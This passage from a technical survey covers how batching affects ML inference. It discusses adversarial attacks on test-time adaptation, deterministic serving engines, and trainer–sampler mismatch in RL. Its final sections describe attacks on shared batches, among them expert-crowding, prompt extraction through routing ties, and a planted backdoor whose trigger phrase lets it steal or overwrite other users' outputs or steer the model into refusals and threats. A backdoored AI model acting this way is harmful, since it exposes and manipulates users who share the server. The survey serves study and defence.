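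Whether a server applies the outlier rule depends on its settings. The quantisation function in bitsandbytes, the library that implements LLM.int8(), uses one scale per row and by default holds back no outliers, according to Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation*. The documentation of vLLM 0.9.0 gives a default threshold of 6.0 for models that use this library, but the default settings enable 4-bit loading, not 8-bit. The 4-bit mode compresses only the weights, so it needs no scale for activations. These defaults apply to one library in an old vLLM release, and an engine can use other 8-bit methods with their own scales. Knowing that a server runs a model "in 8 bits" is therefore not enough to tell whether other users' values can affect an answer.

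### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation makes an explicit calculation over the whole batch. It is common in image classifiers, where each layer produces many channels, each measuring the strength of one feature. For each channel, the layer calculates

y = γ(z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where z is the value before normalisation and y the value after it. The mean μ and variance σ² determine how the layer shifts and rescales z. The model learns γ and β during training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

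In training mode, a batch normalisation layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² from the current batch and updates running averages of them. In inference mode, it uses the stored averages for every input, as *MedBN* (2024) describes. This applies the same fixed formula to each input, which removes the functional dependence on the rest of the batch. RMSNorm never has this dependence because it normalises each token separately.

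In training mode, the other inputs in a batch can change the sign of an input's normalised value. Suppose a channel has one value per input, γ = 1, β = 0 and ε is negligible. If an input with z = 2 shares a batch with inputs whose values are 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 1, the variance is 0.5, and its output is 1.41. If the other values are 2, 3 and 5 instead, the mean is 3, the variance is 1.5, and its output is −0.82. Many networks then apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature would be lost in the second batch.

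Batch statistics would also affect a batch of one. The mean would equal z, so the output would be 0 for any input. In an image model, the layer also averages over the positions within each image, so a single image keeps each feature's spatial pattern but loses its overall strength. A batch of copies of one image would have the same mean and variance as the image alone, so testing with copies would not reveal the dependence on the batch.

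A deployed model can use batch statistics by mistake. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, new models start in training mode, and the programmer has to switch them to inference mode. If they forget, the model normalises each user's input with statistics from the other users' inputs. It also keeps updating its running averages, so those inputs will still affect its outputs even after someone switches it to inference mode.

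### Test-time adaptation

Some developers keep the dependence on purpose. A camera in fog produces images whose statistics differ from those of the training images, and a model that normalises them with the stored averages may perform badly. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. The simplest method, TeBN, replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the current batch. Other methods also change some of the weights after each batch. TENT, for instance, does this to make the model more confident in its predictions.

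*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that show why developers accept this. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, an unadapted model misclassified 43.8% of images. With seven adaptation methods, the error was between 16.4% and 21.0%. But on CIFAR-100-C, which has ten times as many classes, adaptation with TENT raised the error from 46.2% to 60.3%, even without an attacker.

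Adaptation that uses only statistics from the current batch affects only users whose inputs are in that batch. If adaptation changes the weights, it also affects later inputs, so the output for one image can depend on everything the model has processed since deployment.

### Malicious inputs in an adapting model

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can use the shared statistics to change the predicted label of someone else's image without touching that image. The paper assumes batches of 200 images, a few of them from the attacker. If 10 of the 200 images each raise a channel's value by some amount, the batch mean rises by 5% of that amount, which shifts the normalised value of every other image. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the malicious images so that the shifts across many channels and layers push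 the victim's image towards a chosen wrong label.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the chosen label. Each range covers six adaptation methods. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes.

| Malicious images out of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 58–81% |
| 10 | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
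| 20 | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 | 83–93% | Nearly 100% | Not reported |

With 10 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack worked best against TeBN. TeBN changes no weights, so shared statistics alone are enough for the attack to work. Wu and colleagues also used the attack to cause errors in general. Twenty malicious images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods in their main comparison.

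These results assume that the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. Su and colleagues objected that a user of an online service would have neither advantage. In their experiments, the attacker knew only the original weights and had to estimate later changes from the model's answers to the attacker's own images. Su and colleagues modified the earlier attack to fit these conditions and designed two new ones. The table shows the error on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C, and the last column gives the result for the better of the two new attacks.

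| Adaptation method | No attack | Modified attack of Wu and colleagues | Attack of Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. Their figures support this for CoTTA and ROID, which average the weights over many updates, so one malicious batch has little influence. But TENT and RPL, which learn from every input without filtering, remain vulnerable to the paper's attack even when the attacker cannot see other users' images. The attack aimed to cause any error, so the table does not show how easily the same attacker could force a particular wrong label.

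Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, tested a more selective attack under similar restrictions. The attacker chooses a label and a trigger, such as a small patch that could appear on a photographed object, aiming to have only images with the trigger receive that label. To prepare, the attacker simulates many batches from their own images. Some images carry the trigger and stand in for victims, some are unchanged, and the rest are faintly altered. The attacker adjusts the alterations until they change the labels of the simulated victims but leave the predictions for the unchanged images much as before.

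The attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of triggered images in CIFAR-10-C and on 88% to 97% in ImageNet-C, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attack, the trigger produced the chosen label in less than 4% of cases. The distribution of predicted labels stayed close to usual, so an operator watching only for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss the attack.

Existing defences reduce the influence of other inputs without removing it. Wu and colleagues mixed the stored statistics with those of the current batch:

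μ = τμ_stored + (1 − τ)μ_batch

The defence treats the variance in the same way. With τ = 0.6, the batch mean had 40% of its former influence, and accuracy on ImageNet-C hardly fell. Combining the defence with a model trained to resist malicious inputs reduced the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20%. Attacks using more malicious images could still overcome the defence.

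*MedBN* replaces the batch mean with the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. Ten malicious values among 200 can shift it by only five places in the ordering of the other 190. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against this defence. CoTTA's averaged weights reduced the success rate to about 13%, but it rose to 41% when they blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images.

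All these experiments used standard image collections, so they do not show how many public services adapt on batches that mix different users' inputs. An operator can rule out the attacks by keeping the stored statistics and fixed weights, but loses the gains from adaptation. Wu and colleagues also point to methods that adapt to each input separately, which avoid the risk but usually perform worse than methods that use the whole batch.

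## How serving engines remove the dependence, and what it costs

An engine removes the batch-size dependence caused by rounding if it always adds a request's numbers in the same order. It can use kernels whose order never changes, or give ordinary kernels a batch of the same shape every time. It can also decode as usual and check the tokens afterwards with a fixed computation, or hold constant the few values that let the batch affect which kernel runs. Each method slows the engine somewhat, because engines vary the order of additions to keep the whole chip busy.

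### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three kinds of operation that contain sums:

1. In normalisation, one core computes the whole sum for a token, even if there are fewer tokens than cores.
2. In matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one configuration for any number of rows and never splits a sum between cores.
3. In attention, the kernel cuts the stored keys and values into splits of a fixed length and merges the partial results in a fixed order.

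The attention rule fixes the length of the splits rather than their number. Suppose a request has 1,000 stored tokens. An ordinary kernel might use four splits in a small batch and only one in a large batch. With a fixed length of 256, the boundaries always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768. If the number of splits were fixed at four instead, the boundaries would fall after tokens 250, 500 and 750 in a text of 1,000 tokens, but after 300, 600 and 900 in a text of 1,200. The sum for token 1,000 would then depend on whether the server processed that token alone or in the same pass as 200 later ones.

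These kernels make inference batch-invariant for a fixed GPU type, software version and number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues removed the need for a fixed number of GPUs with Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which add partial results in one fixed tree order within and between GPUs.

Fixed rules leave part of the chip idle when the batch is small. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is rarely disastrous for matrix multiplication, because split sums help most when both the batch and the model's vectors are small, and the vectors are usually large. It puts the loss at about 20%, and more at very small batch sizes. *LLM-42* found a larger loss on an H100 with matrices from Llama-3.1-8B. NVIDIA's cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second, and the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194, or 63% less.

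Much of that gap comes from a lack of optimisation, since the kernel also doesn't use newer features of the chip. Xin and colleagues used DeepGEMM, a matrix library from DeepSeek, as their batch-invariant kernel. On average it took 0.99 times as long as cuBLAS for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.02 times as long for Llama-3.1-70B. Zhao and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V4 also uses deterministic execution, for debugging and reproducible training, but they give no figure for its overhead.

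Thinking Machines Lab timed a complete engine, vLLM, on one job. The standard version took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 2.1 times as long, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, or 1.6 times the standard time.

### Ordinary kernels with a fixed batch shape

Most ordinary kernels change their order of additions only when the shape of the batch changes. Zhao and colleagues call such a kernel position-invariant. If F is the kernel, X a batch with a fixed number of rows and P any reordering of those rows, then

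F(PX) = P F(X)

Moving a request to another row therefore moves its result but doesn't change it. This is a weaker property than batch invariance, because the result may still change with the number of rows. Their system, CoRun, keeps that number constant:

1. It processes each new prompt alone, so no other request can affect the shape of its prefill.
2. It pads every decode step to the maximum number of requests, 256 in their tests, with dummy tokens.
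3. It turns off splitting in decode attention and adds partial sums from several GPUs in a fixed tree, because the usual versions of these two operations are not position-invariant.
4. It gives each request its own stream of random numbers, which stays with the request when it changes rows.

The guarantee follows by induction. Prefill always leaves a given request in the same state, and each decode step always produces the same next token and new state from a given state. The output therefore does not depend on the other requests in the batch, the request's row or its arrival time, as long as the hardware, software and padded size stay the same.

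Zhao and colleagues built CoRun into vLLM 0.25.0 and tested it on three large models: Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's own batch-invariant mode. To check that outputs did not depend on batch size, they ran each of 32 prompts alone and then in a batch of 32 on every model, comparing up to eight output tokens per prompt. All tokens and log-probabilities matched exactly, though eight tokens would be too few if they had compared only the text.

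Isolated prefill slows CoRun the most. When 256 requests arrived at once, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and decoded nothing. Padding also wastes computation when traffic is light. With only one active request, CoRun became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. The system therefore suits large evaluations and training runs better than a chat service with quiet periods. In one test with DeepSeek-V3, however, CoRun was faster than standard vLLM because it never mixes prefill and decode in the same step. The model's attention software cannot replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations when a step mixes them.

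*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) avoids isolated prefill by fixing the shape of a group of prompts. The main version, BlockLock-Rows, always processes B requests in rows of W tokens, where W is the prompt length rounded up to a size class. The protected request keeps its row and its position within that row, so the lengths of its neighbours no longer affect it. A second version, BlockLock-Pack, lays all the prompts end to end in a block of B × W tokens, with the protected request last and a dummy segment filling any gap. It generates an answer only for the protected request, which suits auditing a single output.

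BlockLock's guarantee is narrower than CoRun's, because it covers changes in a request's neighbours but not in B. The same request can still get different answers in a group of four and a group of eight. The guarantee also requires that every operation gives exactly the same result each time for a fixed shape and that the engine passes the stored keys and values unchanged from prefill to decode.

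Even a prompt run alone may not meet the requirement of exact repetition. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt alone four times on an H100, using their CoRun-style baseline with greedy decoding and NVIDIA's cuDNN attention software, and got two different texts. Turning cuDNN attention off made all runs identical. The integer-quantised models and LoRA adapters with atomic additions are other exceptions to the rule that a forward pass repeats exactly.

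BlockLock-Rows took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than standard vLLM, and less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, when running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on groups of four requests with 64 output tokens each. Qi and colleagues also report that it was more than three times as fast as CoRun. This is weak evidence of how CoRun would perform on a busy server, because they timed their own reimplementation of it with four requests in a batch padded to 256 places. When the prompt rows were 4,096 tokens wide, that reimplementation was slightly faster than BlockLock-Rows.

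### Decoding first and checking later

Padding and batch-invariant kernels slow down the generation of every token, even though changing the batch size rarely changes a token. *LLM-42* instead adapts speculative decoding to generate tokens with ordinary kernels and correct the few that differ from a fixed reference computation.

Suppose the system checks four positions at a time. Prefill, which it runs without mixing requests, supplies the first token T₀, and ordinary decoding proposes the next three tokens. The system then proceeds as follows:

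1. It runs T₀ and the three proposed tokens through the model in one pass of fixed shape, which produces a reference token for each of the next four positions.
2. If all three proposals match, it accepts them, together with the fourth reference token.
3. If the second proposal differs, it accepts the first proposal and the second reference token, discards the rest and resumes decoding from there.
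4. It replaces the keys and values stored during decoding with those from the checking pass, even where the tokens match. Otherwise, small differences in them could affect later tokens.

The user sees a token only after this check. Every checking pass adds at least one correct token, so the process cannot get stuck. The final text is what the fixed computation would produce, whatever happened during ordinary decoding. Rollbacks can occur at different points in different runs, so a token may occupy a different row in the checking pass. The checking kernels must therefore be position-invariant.

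A check of only a few tokens uses the chip poorly, while a long one discards more work when it finds an error. The system recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 per request, and 46.4% when it checked 256. To avoid both problems, *LLM-42* checks short stretches from several requests together.

A server can apply LLM-42 to only the requests that need it, which the other approaches usually cannot do. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. Turning on its deterministic mode for one of them cut this to 415, because all the requests then had to use the slower kernels. LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second when one request had to be deterministic.

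The results are less favourable when every request needs the guarantee. In *LLM-42*'s own tests, with no new requests arriving, the method was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues measured its median latency at 3.9 to 5.1 times that of their own system, Detent. An improved baseline explains part of the disagreement, because SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the version Xin and colleagues used as in the version originally tested.

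Zhao and colleagues also found that LLM-42, checking 64 proposed tokens at a time, rejected 17.9% of them for Qwen3-8B, 24.3% for Qwen3-32B and 45.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. This would fit the close gating scores that He and colleagues found, but comparing three models doesn't isolate the cause. The results still suggest that checking adds more overhead for mixture-of-experts models. Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces the overhead by checking only where the leading tokens are close enough for rounding to change the choice.

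### Fixing the values that select a kernel

The batch affects the kernels' settings through only a few values, so an engine can fix those values and keep many of its fast kernels. Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, does this in two stages.

First, a solver finds the smallest set of intermediate values that includes at least one value on every path from the batch to a kernel setting. It then replaces each value in the set with a constant, called a pin. Xin and colleagues needed six pins for Llama-3.1-70B, three for attention and three for sums across GPUs, and three more for the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

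Next, a tuner chooses the constants. It relies on the fact that attention, matrix multiplication, expert layers and sums across GPUs normally run one after another. If a_f is the choice for one of these operations, T_f the time that operation takes and C the time for everything else, the total is

T = C + Σ T_f(a_f)

The tuner can therefore minimise the time for each operation separately. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the search from 1,607,040 combinations to 3,020 individual settings, of which the tuner had to measure only 76. The times do not add up perfectly, but the largest deviation was 1.04%, so the combination the tuner finds should be within about 2.1% of the best one.

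The chosen constants then stay fixed while the server runs. Detent guarantees batch invariance if the user supplies kernels that are invariant at fixed settings and if each output depends mathematically only on its own input. The guarantee holds for one model, one deployment and one set of constants, so if the operator retunes the system, the same request may produce different output bits.

Xin and colleagues tested Detent in SGLang and vLLM on four H100 GPUs, using chats and long scientific papers as traffic. Averaged over the loads for each type of traffic, Detent's median latency per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engine. The engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard engine. On individual loads, Detent's ratio ranged from 1.01 to 1.22. These are the developers' measurements of their own system. To check that their standard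 baseline was not artificially slow, they replaced its matrix and cross-GPU kernels with Detent's, which made it 0.6% slower for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8% slower for Llama-3.1-70B.

Speed depends on tuning the constants for the traffic being served. When Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on long papers with constants tuned for chats, latency per token was 4.17 times as high as with the right constants, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 15% in the same test. Outputs remain batch-invariant even with the wrong constants, so a change in traffic slows inference without making it less reproducible.

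### Why the measured costs differ

Inference in an engine's own deterministic mode takes from about a third longer to ten times as long, depending on the estimate. The table converts throughput losses into time, so a 50% loss is listed as taking twice as long.

| Source | Engine | Workload | Time relative to the standard engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with the first batch-invariant kernels | One timed job | 2.1, later 1.6 |
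| LMSYS | SGLang, 2025 | 256 requests at once, with lengths typical of reinforcement learning | 1.34 on average |
| *LLM-42* | SGLang 0.5.3 | Llama-3.1-8B, all requests available at the start | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| *LLM-42* | SGLang 0.5.3 | Llama-3.1-8B, 12 and 18 requests per second | 2.2 and 3.7 (median latency) |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B, groups of four | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0 | Three large models with experts | Up to 3.8 |
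| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 2026 | Two models on four GPUs, various loads | 1.6 to 6.3 (median latency per token) |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM 0.26.0 | Two models on four GPUs, high loads and long papers sent one or eight at a time | 2.8 to 10.3 (median latency per token) |

Queues explain the largest values. *LLM-42* measured the same mode on the same model both ways, and the slowdown was far greater when requests kept arriving. In a simple model with one server and random arrivals, a request that takes time S to process spends on average

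S / (1 − λS)

in the system, where λ is the arrival rate. If S is 1 second and a request arrives every 2 seconds on average, the result is 2 seconds. If processing takes 1.5 seconds instead, the result is 6 seconds, so a slowdown of 1.5 makes users wait three times as long. At 0.7 arrivals per second, the slower server cannot keep up, and the queue grows without limit.

Xin and colleagues ran all systems at up to the highest load that the standard engine could sustain, which was too much for the slower deterministic modes. The largest ratios between those modes and Detent, 6.1 and 9.2, came from runs in which the queue kept growing. When Xin and colleagues reran two cases with each system at a load it could handle, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. The figures without arriving traffic are more relevant for running a fixed set of test questions. On the GSM8K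 problems, with 8 or 64 requests at a time, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.38 to 1.76 times as long as Detent.

The slowdown also depends on the number of GPUs. The modes that Xin and colleagues tested used a slow but fixed algorithm for sums across GPUs, which a model on one GPU doesn't need. For matrix multiplication, vLLM's mode used a kernel written in the programming language Triton, while SGLang's used the faster DeepGEMM. Zhao and colleagues found that matrix multiplication accounted for most of the extra time in vLLM, where a decode step with 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. A single figure for the slowdown from determinism is therefore of little use without the engine version, the number of GPUs and the load.

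### What vLLM and SGLang support

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the engine's documentation page for the feature, still describes it as a beta version. An operator turns it on for the whole server with one environment variable. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the generation of the A100 onwards, on three architectures of AMD's Instinct chips, and on Intel GPUs that support Triton.

vLLM's developers have tested the mode on models including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, several generations of Qwen, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both sizes of GPT-OSS, and smaller models from Mistral, Microsoft and IBM. Other models may work, but the documentation doesn't confirm that they do. The mode also splits the sums for LoRA adapters into eight parts and adds them in a fixed order, which avoids the atomic additions that Balusamy and Mohan found in vLLM's standard mode.

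When a model is spread over several GPUs, vLLM still does not guarantee batch invariance if the size of the data in a cross-GPU sum is not a multiple of 16 bytes. Suppose each token's vector has 2,050 numbers of two bytes each. A step with one token sends 4,100 bytes, which is not a multiple of 16, while a step with four tokens sends 16,400 bytes, which is. The engine may use different algorithms for the two steps, so the batch size can again affect the result. All the models on the tested list avoid this problem because their vector lengths are multiples of eight.

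The mode is changing quickly enough that published measurements go out of date. Xin and colleagues timed a version that replaced vLLM's fast cross-GPU kernel with a slower tree algorithm from NVIDIA's communication library. According to the current documentation, vLLM now keeps its own kernel and makes it add values in a fixed order. The overhead on several GPUs may therefore be lower than the 2.8 to 10.3 in the table.

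SGLang's deterministic mode also applies to the whole server. It uses batch-invariant matrix and normalisation kernels, one split in attention, one configuration for expert layers and a fixed tree for sums across GPUs. LMSYS attributed most of the original slowdown to unoptimised matrix and attention kernels. At that time, prefix caching was incomplete for two of the attention libraries, FlashInfer and Triton. Xin and colleagues tested the 2026 version using FlashAttention-3 with prefix caching on, and it passed all their batch-invariance tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

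Those tests used greedy decoding. For random sampling, SGLang derives the random numbers from a seed, so the same request draws the same numbers in any batch. This worked when every request in the batch sampled by temperature alone. But when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens, seeded answers changed in all 20 tests by Xin and colleagues. An operator who relies on seeds would have to keep requests with different sampling methods in separate batches.

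### Why reinforcement learning needs matching bits

Developers train many language models further by reinforcement learning. An inference engine, the sampler, generates answers to a set of problems, and a program scores them. A trainer then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest form, on-policy training, assumes that the answers come from exactly the model the trainer is updating.

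In practice, the trainer and the sampler compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, even with identical weights. vLLM (2025) explains that the two usually run different reduction algorithms. Inference kernels suit small batches and low latency, while training kernels spread large batches over the whole chip. The sampler also produces an answer one token at a time, whereas the trainer processes the finished text in one pass. Pre-training largely avoids the problem because it normally uses one fixed batch size and has no separate sampler.

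The discrepancy grows with the length of the answer. If pᵢ is the trainer's probability for token i and qᵢ is the sampler's, the ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer is

exp(Σ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ))

If the two programs' log-probabilities for each token typically differ by 0.01, with random sign, the differences over 1,000 tokens typically sum to about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32. One program then assigns the whole answer about 1.4 times the probability that the other does, so the trainer is training on answers sampled from a slightly different model.

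A batch-invariant sampler alone does not solve this, because the trainer must also use the same order of additions. Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K for 100 steps and counted the tokens for which both programs computed exactly the same probability:

| Sampler and trainer | Tokens with identical probabilities |
|---|---|
| Standard SGLang and a standard trainer | 1.0% to 47.7% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode and a trainer with batch-invariant kernels | 9.9% to 63.9% |
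| Detent's kernels and constants in both | 100% |

In the second combination, each program was batch-invariant, but their kernels still added numbers in different orders. The third combination took 1.03 times as long as the standard sampler to generate a token, and the second took 1.47 times as long for the sampler and trainer together.

They then tested whether matching bits can prevent a training run from failing. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a bfloat16 recipe already known to collapse. The standard run's average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at the first attempt fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching bits, the run stayed stable through step 600 and its reward reached 0.843, but the run took 1.18 times as long per token.

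This is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, because the recipe was the same in both runs. But the experiment used one small model and a recipe chosen because it fails, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training runs collapse. It also doesn't show that exact equality is necessary. The recipe came from earlier work that had reduced the mismatch by switching to float16, an option Xin and colleagues did not include in their comparison. Exact equality added 18% to the time per token, and it lets a developer rule out one possible cause of failure in a long and expensive run.

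Developers have since tried to make exact agreement between trainer and sampler easier to maintain. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports that an earlier project achieved it by using the same kernels in vLLM and in TorchTitan, a training library, but had to keep two matching copies of the model's code. Later work shared one model definition between the two programs and extended exact agreement to Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that replaces ordinary attention and that trainers and samplers normally compute by different methods.

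### What these methods cannot remove

None of these methods removes functional dependence. The system by Xin and colleagues requires each output to be mathematically a function of its own input alone, and the proof by Zhao and colleagues includes this as a step. Limited expert capacity breaks this condition, even if every kernel is batch-invariant.

Fixing the shape of the batch removes a little more of the dependence. With 256 rows in every decode step, each expert's capacity stays constant regardless of the number of active requests, but the contents of those requests still determine which tokens each expert processes. CoRun's isolated prefill goes further, because a prompt that runs alone doesn't compete with other requests for expert capacity. That competition returns as soon as the request joins the others in decode. Checking tokens afterwards has the same weakness if the checking pass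 combines several requests, since the reference tokens would then depend on the combination. Qi and colleagues tested only models without experts and list dropped tokens as a problem for future work.

The same limit applies to a quantisation scale computed over the whole batch. The 8-bit format can work, since vLLM lists an 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen3-30B-A3B among the models that passed its tests. But an operator who turns on a deterministic mode for an untested model has to check that no layer mixes data from different requests.

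## Attacks that use the shared batch or its rounding

People who share a server expect that other users cannot read or change their answers. Functional dependence can break this expectation, because the model computes one user's answer partly from another user's data. Rounding dependence is harder to exploit, but someone who alters a model before deployment can make a tiny rounding difference change a chosen answer. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack, mostly under conditions that favour the attacker.

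### Crowding out another user's tokens

If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, an attacker can fill an expert before another user's tokens reach it. Hayes and colleagues tested this on Mixtral-8×7B after adding a capacity limit, which the released model does not have. Their attacker doesn't need the model's weights but has considerable control over the batch:

- The attacker writes every request in the batch except the victim's.
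- The victim's request always comes last, where it is most likely to find experts full.
- The attacker can run the batch again and again with the same victim's request.
- The attacker sees the resulting logits.

The victim's prompt was a 12-token request for the sum of 1 and 1. The attacker added seven 12-token requests, which brought the batch to 96 tokens, and each expert had room for 38 of them. In each round, the attack replaced some of the attacker's tokens at random and kept the changes that brought the model closer to a wrong answer. At the start, the attacker's tokens filled 37 of the 38 places in one expert and the victim's token filled the last one. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38, and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

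The model gave its original answer, "2", a probability of only 25.9%, and gave "1" about 20%, so their logits were only about 0.26 apart. Hayes and colleagues attribute the low probability to their use of a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore does not show that losing an expert would overturn an answer with a large margin.

They repeated the attack with different values of the slack C, the ratio of an expert's capacity to the average load. The table adds the number of places, calculated from the capacity formula.

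| Slack C | Places per expert | Did the attack cause an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | Yes |
| 2 | 48 | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | No |
| 4 | 96 | No |

The attack failed from C = 2 upwards, but it is impossible only at C = 4, where every expert has room for the whole batch. The other settings may still be vulnerable, because the attacker's 84 tokens could fill 48, 58 or even 77 places if the router sent nearly all of them to the same expert. Random search did not find such tokens, but Hayes and colleagues expect a search guided by the model's gradients to be much more efficient.

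An attacker who knows the weights can also target a particular expert. When each expert had 20 places, one expert in the first layer initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. Within 28 rounds, the search found requests that displaced all six.

A practical attack would need the same malicious requests to work against prompts the attacker has not seen. Hayes and colleagues tried their requests on two other sums. The probability of the correct answer fell by less than two percentage points for both, and one answer became wrong. They call this evidence anecdotal.

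Removing the capacity limit prevents the attack completely. Shuffling the rows, raising C and choosing experts partly at random each stopped the search in their tests, but none of these is guaranteed to work. For sensitive requests, they suggest running the batch twice in different orders and investigating if the answers differ substantially. They are unsure whether the attack is a practical risk. A user of a public service cannot normally choose the victim's row or see the victim's logits, and the available evidence suggests that most open models run without a limit.

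### Reading another user's prompt

Under expert-choice routing, where each expert selects the K tokens with the highest scores for it, an attacker may be able to find out what another user wrote. Yona and colleagues showed how to do this by guessing one token at a time. An attacker who knows the beginning of a secret message sends a request with the same beginning followed by a guess at the next token, and uses other requests to fill all but one of an expert's places. The guess and the secret token then compete for the last place.

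If the guess is wrong, the two tokens generally have different scores, and the one with the higher score gets the place regardless of row order. If the guess is right, the scores are equal and the software gives the place to the token that comes first. The attacker therefore runs the batch twice, with the two rows swapped the second time. If the output for the attacker's own request changes as it would if it lost this expert, the guess was right.

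Yona and colleagues ran the attack on the first two layers of Mixtral, after changing its router to expert choice. The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled letter by letter, so each character had only 27 possible values (the alphabet and a space). The attack recovered 996 words completely and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. On average, it took up to 100 queries to the target model per character.

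These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker must have a copy of the weights, control the order of the rows and be able to make the server process the secret message repeatedly alongside the attacker's requests. The attack also relies on how one version of PyTorch breaks ties on a GPU. Yona and colleagues rounded some of the model's values to five digits because small rounding differences could otherwise give different scores to two tokens that should tie.

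The attack would also be much more expensive on a complete model. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of possible guesses, so replacing 27 characters with Mixtral's 32,000 tokens would multiply it by about 1,200. A language model that suggested likely continuations could reduce this. To interpret the outputs, the attacker also has to work out which experts may have processed the token. With n experts in each of L layers, there are

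2ⁿᴸ

combinations. This is 65,536 for the two layers in the experiment but more than four billion for four layers. Yona and colleagues used a shortcut that examines fewer combinations, but still consider the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

A simpler version only checks whether the victim sent a particular message that the attacker already has in full. It takes two queries to the target model, because the attacker can predict which experts process each token. The attacker still needs the same control over the batch.

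Keeping each user's data separate when experts select tokens would stop the leak, but this is impractical during decoding. Yona and colleagues also suggest randomising the row order, the experts' capacity or the routing, because the attack works only if the guess and the secret token compete for an expert's last place.

### Building a leak into the model

An attacker who can alter a model before deployment does not have to find an existing leak. Küchler and colleagues added operations to a model's computation graph, which specifies the operations that the model performs and how data passes between them. The additions form a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Here the condition is a secret phrase in the attacker's prompt. When the phrase appears, the backdoor can do one of three things:

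- "Get" copies the victim's output to the attacker.
- "Set" replaces the victim's output with the attacker's.
- "Steer" changes the model's internal computation for the victim so that the answer moves in a chosen direction.

Get and set copy memory between rows of the batch, so they always work once the phrase activates them. Neither gives the attacker the victim's question, but steering can make the model repeat the question in its answer, where the attacker could then read it.

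Steering is less certain to work because it acts on the model's internal values. Küchler and colleagues tested it on three language models, with seven choices of layer for each. The table gives the success rate for the best choice, with the unaltered model's rate in brackets.

| Aim | Gemma-2B-IT | Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct | Apertus-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin by repeating the user's question | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
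| Refuse to help | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user to a security team | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Other layers sometimes had much lower success rates. For refusals on Gemma, the worst layer's rate was only 9%. This doesn't protect users, because an attacker can try all the layers before distributing the model.

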